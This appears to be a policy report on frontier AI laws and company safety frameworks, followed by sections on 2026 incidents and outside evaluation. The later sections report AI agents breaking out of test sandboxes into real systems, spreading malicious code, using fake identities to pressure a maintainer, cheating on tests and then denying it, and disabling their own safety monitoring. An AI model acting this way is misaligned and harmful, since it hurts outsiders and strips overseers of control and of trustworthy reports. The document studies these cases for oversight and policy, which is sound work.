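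The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It also calls for outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a company can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Meta refused, and complained that the Code went far beyond the law.

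In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a new approach. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill that followed, SB 53, calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 53's effective date is 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

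Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out the law's four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California bills, the framework must describe how the company approaches using national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The company must also describe how it sets and assesses its own thresholds. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

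Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI early in 2026 of breaking SB 53. The group said OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Whether the company had broken the law therefore depended on what it had meant by its own policy.

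New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's and kept several provisions of their own. They dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. California's text lets developers decide how safe a model must be, so it is hardly more specific on that point.

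Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, which could make New York's law stronger than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

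| Text | Who sets the risk threshold | Who judges whether a model has reached it | What the company discloses | What officials can penalise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company, with input from "trusted actors" | The company | Its framework, and progress except where secrecy is justified | Nothing |
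| EU Code and AI Act | The company, for four risks that the Code names | The company, but the AI Office can investigate and overrule it | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | Breaches of the Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The state defines a catastrophe and the company sets the capability thresholds | The company | Framework and model reports to the public, and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state | Missing documents, misleading statements and breaches of the company's own framework, up to $1 million each |
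| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, unless the new office writes rules | The company | Much as in California, plus a statement identifying the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

California defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. The state lets each company decide how close its models may come to causing one. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, while the EU's maximum is $1.2 billion. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a model off the market.

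### How Anthropic's policy has changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed more since 2023 than the laws that borrowed from it. The May 2025 version allowed the company to release a model that had crossed a danger threshold only with the safeguards the threshold required. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry.

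Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". The company argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong protections. It now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only for safeguards already in place, because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

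OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list that September, two months after the EU's Code had listed it among its four risks. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Code influenced Google.

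Anthropic has strengthened other parts of its policy. It now publishes regular risk reports, shows unredacted copies to at least 200 employees, and commissions an outside check each year on whether it followed its procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Oxford-based research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

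The most important threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. In the policy's example, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double speed, they would make two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

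In April Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress from other sources slowed to a threefold gain a year and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold, AI would account for much of the progress, but the overall pace would be the same as before. Anthropic says it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and in this case the trend might simply continue. The choice is defensible and the company published it, but it also made the threshold harder to reach while its models were getting closer to it.

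METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. It therefore made the announcement before its existing models had clearly met the threshold, whereas a critic of self-assessment would expect a company to announce late. It was also writing to investors, who can sue over false statements under securities laws from the 1930s.

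Self-assessment also affects what a company is willing to promise. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It judged the safety risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The change may have been sensible, since rushing makes tests worse. But if a similar deadline appeared in a framework under SB 53, missing it by three days could break the law, which gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

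Anthropic has dealt with this by keeping two sets of documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and uses its own definition of "catastrophic risk", while a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal duties. The separation makes it harder for California to enforce the more ambitious promises, although the state's ban on misleading statements might still apply to them. Anthropic attributes the February rewrite to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone, and does not mention the fines.

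### Is this legal endogeneity?

Edelman found that courts came to treat employers' own procedures as evidence that they obeyed civil rights law. The AI laws give firms similar room to define their own compliance. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and writes the document by which the state will judge it. "Industry-consensus best practices" means whatever the leading companies agree to do, so if they agreed on a low standard, the law would expect less of them. Anthropic counts SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code among its policy's successes, and says the principles behind voluntary standards helped inform them.

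The duties that survived into law were mostly ones that the more careful companies already met. SB 1047's limits on dangerous releases and its audits went beyond what companies were doing, and SB 53 has neither. An earlier draft of SB 53 included outside audits, but legislators dropped them shortly before the final vote. AI companies had called such audits too burdensome in other states. New York dropped its ban on risky releases and cut its maximum fines by 90 percent.

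But the companies did not write these laws alone. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists its sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Much of the industry did not want such laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, argued that existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. The laws also contain duties that voluntary policies did not. California protects employees who report dangers and requires incident reports, and New York's regulator can add rules that companies have not chosen. Three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the EU required companies to assess manipulation, and it can overrule the companies' judgements.

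*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the relationship between governments and companies as a "coevolution". That fits the drafting of these laws better than Edelman's theory, which mainly concerns what happens to a vague law after a legislature passes it. It is too early to tell whether the AI laws will follow the same path as civil rights law. They will have done so if a court accepts the existence of a framework as proof that a company took reasonable care, without asking whether its thresholds were any good, but not if New York's new office rejects a threshold as too lax. California is less able to reject a lax threshold, because SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds but not to make them strict.

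For now, the EU's rules are the least shaped by the companies they regulate, because officials chose the four risks and can reject a company's assessment. California's law is the closest to Edelman's pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law from June 2026, closely follows California's, New York's and Illinois's rules, so wording that began in company policies may soon apply nationally. Companies have also become more direct in trying to shape the law. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the same week as that draft.

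The cycle has begun again with outside evaluators who work inside a company. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit them. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By November Amodei was proposing that the law require embedded evaluators, and he cited the accord as support. Because Anthropic admitted such evaluators first, its arrangements are likely to shape any law that requires them, as its safety framework shaped earlier law.

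### What voluntary practice can teach lawmakers

Defenders of this process argue that the companies' experiments showed lawmakers what was possible. In 2023 nobody knew whether a developer could block requests for help with biological weapons without ruining its product. Anthropic built filters to do it, found the drawbacks acceptable, and saw some rivals adopt similar ones. Legislators can then require a safeguard with less fear of demanding the impossible. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball expects the practices of leading companies to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. A law also binds companies that never wanted a framework, and makes it riskier for any company to abandon its own.

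The history of Anthropic's thresholds supports this defence. If Congress had written the company's 2023 tests into law, officials would have spent 2025 enforcing quick biology tests that no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic's own experts had expected those tests to work. This is a good reason to let testing methods change, as Amodei argued when he warned California against prescriptive rules in 2024.

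But voluntary practice shows only what companies were willing to try. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent within a few years, which manufacturers said they could not do. The government postponed the deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. If lawmakers had based the law on what carmakers were already doing, they would probably have required much smaller cuts. The AI equivalent might be protecting models from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services, which Anthropic says no company can do without government help.

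Lawmakers can also learn from the leading companies without letting each company set its own limit. The EPA already does this for toxic air pollutants by basing its limits on the cleanest plants. An AI regulator could likewise collect every developer's thresholds and safeguards, pick the strongest that had worked in practice, and make them the minimum for all. It would need the frameworks themselves, which the laws now supply.

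New York's new office is the American body best placed to try, because it can write rules and enforce them. But it may not get the chance, because the FRONTIER Act would override New York's law along with California's. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft from the same two representatives the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

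## What AI labs report about failures and what outside testing adds

California, New York and the EU now require developers to report serious incidents, but the company still writes the first account of what went wrong and suggests a cause. In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into other people's computer systems. Anthropic published one explanation in July and a different one in September. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, reran a failure from one of its own tests under changed conditions to find out which explanations the results supported.

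### Anthropic's two explanations

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

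Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It argued that the models had some reason to treat everything they could reach as part of the simulation. It was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. In August the company still called the incidents a "failure of operational security" but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned", TechSpot reported.

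By September, Anthropic had revised its July explanation, which relied on the models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in these notes. Anthropic wrote that it should have "avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its researchers had since restarted the models at various points in the incidents and changed the evidence about whether the systems were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence that they were real became clearer, and stopped only when the researchers made it unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the original evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company now called the behaviour misaligned and identified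 two forms, biased reasoning and recklessness.

The reruns also cast doubt on the July comparison of the models. The newest model kept attacking in most reruns, so its restraint in the actual incident may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had been the only model to continue after recognising a real target. In the reruns, it attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer briefing might have prevented much of the damage it did.

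Anthropic found a fourth incident only because it had agreed to an outside review. While collecting records for METR in August, staff discovered that their search had missed a batch of tests, one of which contained a break-in from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That result calls for some caution because the scan relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million records flagged in the first pass, and Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have led one of its AI monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

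### Why the choice of word matters

Companies used three words for these and similar failures, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Word | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misconfiguration | Somebody set up the test wrongly | Seal off the test and check the contractor's work |
| Benign | An agent tried too hard to finish a permitted task | Give clearer instructions |
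| Misaligned | Training left the model too willing to do harm | Change the training, test for the behaviour and perhaps delay the release |

The description "misconfiguration" was accurate. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had had no internet connection, as it intended. But, like Boeing's account of MCAS, the description left out something officials needed to know. An official who accepted it would have inspected test environments and had little reason to ask how the same model behaves when a customer deliberately gives it internet access.

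The word "misaligned" also affects who gets the blame. Irregular shared responsibility for a misconfiguration, but only Anthropic trains Claude. In September the company therefore chose the word that reflected worse on itself, before METR had investigated, though it knew METR would see the records. The word did suit Anthropic in one way, because the company cites the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as a reason to slow frontier development, a policy it already supported. But it also found that the models had stuck to their assigned task and had not hidden what they did, and it thought them unlikely to act this way in ordinary use. That last point is a prediction, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release had given no warning of the incidents.

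### How the UK institute replayed its own test

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found that in ten of them an agent had acted against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Of the 19 actions AISI listed, Mythos 5 took 17 and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

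AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do. The Record reported that AISI acknowledged its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. It had also set the models a task with no apparent solution, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction (Cyber Daily quotes its explanation). The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing filters. In early August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real.

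When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model writes a summary and continues from it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay that started from the summary Mythos 5 had written just before it submitted the malicious code. The researchers replaced words such as "persona", which made real people sound fictional, and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it fell outside the task.

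### What the replay ruled out

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included the full 16 clarifications, so a lack of information alone probably doesn't explain its behavior. After about four clarifications, it usually answered the questions correctly and agreed that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with an attempt, but the clarifications made no visible difference to the rate.

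A direct order worked much better, and Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". This partly supports Willison and AISI's own admission, since a sentence forbidding attacks on outsiders would probably have prevented most of the trouble. But in the other three runs the model attacked despite the written prohibition, which poor test design does not explain.

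Mythos 5 was capable enough to interpret the evidence, yet Järviniemi and colleagues found that it made 15 kinds of bad inference more often than less capable Claude models did. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was staged, although many programmers keep such files. At other times it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so this attack must be the intended one. All these errors favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fictional. If the errors were random, some would have favoured the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a conclusion's usefulness influences whether the model reaches it.

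Similar behaviour appeared in other tests. The institute placed eight models in 100 other invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because these models often noted that they might be taking an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. The low rates could mean that the models have become safer or that they have learned to recognise the test. GPT-6 Astra presented the opposite problem, because it wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

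The cause in training also remains unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues think that training may have favoured models whose reasoning let them finish the task, but they could not test this without the developer's data. Anthropic, which had the data, investigated and found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on.

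Both investigations depend heavily on what models write about themselves. A week before Anthropic's first account, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Results also depend on how a question is worded. In the replay, six of seven models often attacked after agreeing that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answer and action in three models.

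AISI had designed the test it was investigating, so it had an interest in blaming the model, while Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test. AISI still accepted part of the responsibility, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. The company called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Because the two groups shared findings as they worked, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a third review.

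### OpenAI's breach in Australia and its weakened monitors

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age article from November 2026, reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months officials could not look for harm to patients or ask what else the agent had reached. OpenAI may itself have been unaware of the breach for some of that time. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August, and the two organisations it first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either. A duty to report incidents helps only after someone has detected them.

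By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had also published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Officials can use OpenAI's list to see what kinds of failure occur, but not whether the problem is growing, because it gives a count of cases rather than a rate such as nine runs out of 43.

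On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

"Benign" is a guess about why the agents acted, and the monitoring was weaker whatever their motives. The UK replay also makes persistence a less reassuring explanation, since the researchers suspect that Mythos 5 attacked because it was eager to finish a task. The false denial is harder to attribute to persistence, though a model can also be mistaken about its own earlier actions. In a similar replay, testers could restore the monitoring, forbid the agents to touch it and count how often they did so anyway. If they never did, OpenAI's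 explanation would look much stronger.

### Cryptography results that experts could check

Outsiders can check a company's account much faster when the evidence is a mathematical proof. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One of its internal models had found the results. Three papers supported the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth described a new attack, a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems with a special structure. Software had checked the proofs line by line.

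The attack sounded alarming because the US government's newest encryption standards also rely on lattices. Before the end of the month, a panel of cryptographers calling itself the Cryptography Incident Review Group published an *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack did not break the two main standards, but it expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue switching to the new methods. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

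The checkers had everything they needed because the evidence was public and they could read it without access to the model. Many experts in the field do not work for AI companies, and NIST had its own specialists and a strong reason to find any weakness in its standards. None of this applies to the Mythos 5 incidents, where an outsider needed private records, the model and the company's consent.

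Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about some cryptographic weaknesses that they have not published. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. US officials also saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster switch to newer methods. The companies have good reason for secrecy, since publishing a weakness would help attackers, but for now the public has to rely on officials' ability to judge the findings.

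### What evaluators may see and publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026, on terms that changed during the year. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) examined the argument, using some non-public material, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

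For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. That month, Anthropic gave METR's researchers much the same access to its internal systems as its own staff have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

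Wider access let METR learn more, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up its rivals. METR had secured the right to disclose that cuts were made and whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but well short of the cryptographers' position.

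Evaluators also depend on employees who are free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

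The accounts could both be partly true, because somebody can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it ought to have. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to judge whether that happened. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Staff who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less, whichever side is right about these three. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the break-ins addresses this problem by permitting employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for only eight weeks, though the two sides can extend it.

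### What governments can test for themselves

Public testing bodies could examine the evidence that METR had to leave out, if companies gave it to them. Three of the most important of these bodies have very different powers.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal status | Research organisation in a government department | Part of NIST | Part of the European Commission |
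| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | By agreement |
| Power to demand access to a model on the EU market | None | None | Yes, including through its source code |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | None | None | Yes, through the Commission |
| Resources | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not testers |

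The British institute has no legal power to make a company cooperate, but it has had unusual access. For the replay, it read the full chains of thought of models from Anthropic and OpenAI and ran the models without their hacking filters, which an ordinary customer can't do. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists voluntary collaborations with the two companies, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. The institute's staff have also attacked frontier companies' internal monitors, the kind of system that OpenAI's agents interfered with, to find weaknesses. A company that disliked the results could presumably end such an arrangement. This gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, as Black and Lodge's regulators did with the industries they oversaw. The October study does not seem timid, but it appeared while Anthropic was cooperating.

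CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It too depends on agreements with developers, and it signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. No federal law requires a developer to hand over a model. Both institutes can test publicly downloadable models without permission, and AISI has estimated from such tests that two recent open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Officials need the developer's help to test the strongest American models, which their makers do not release for download.

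Unlike the other two, the EU has the legal power to investigate AI models and act on what it finds. The AI Office can request documents, and if these don't settle a question, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses access risks a fine. But the law cannot supply a team that can run a replay like AISI's. Britain has the skilled staff and much of the raw evidence that real oversight also requires.

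A body with no powers can still influence legislators. Two days after AISI disclosed its incident, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the findings made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which he sponsors with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to Forkast. Anthropic had reported its own incidents a week earlier and described them as mainly an operational failure.

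Amodei has proposed a law requiring evaluators inside the labs, and METR's experience over the year shows what such a law would have to settle. Evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusions without a company veto, and lab staff would need to know that they could speak to the evaluators. Companies will still have legitimate secrets, so a public body would need to receive the unredacted version of each report. In the United States, CAISI is the natural recipient, but it would need enough specialists to question the reports.
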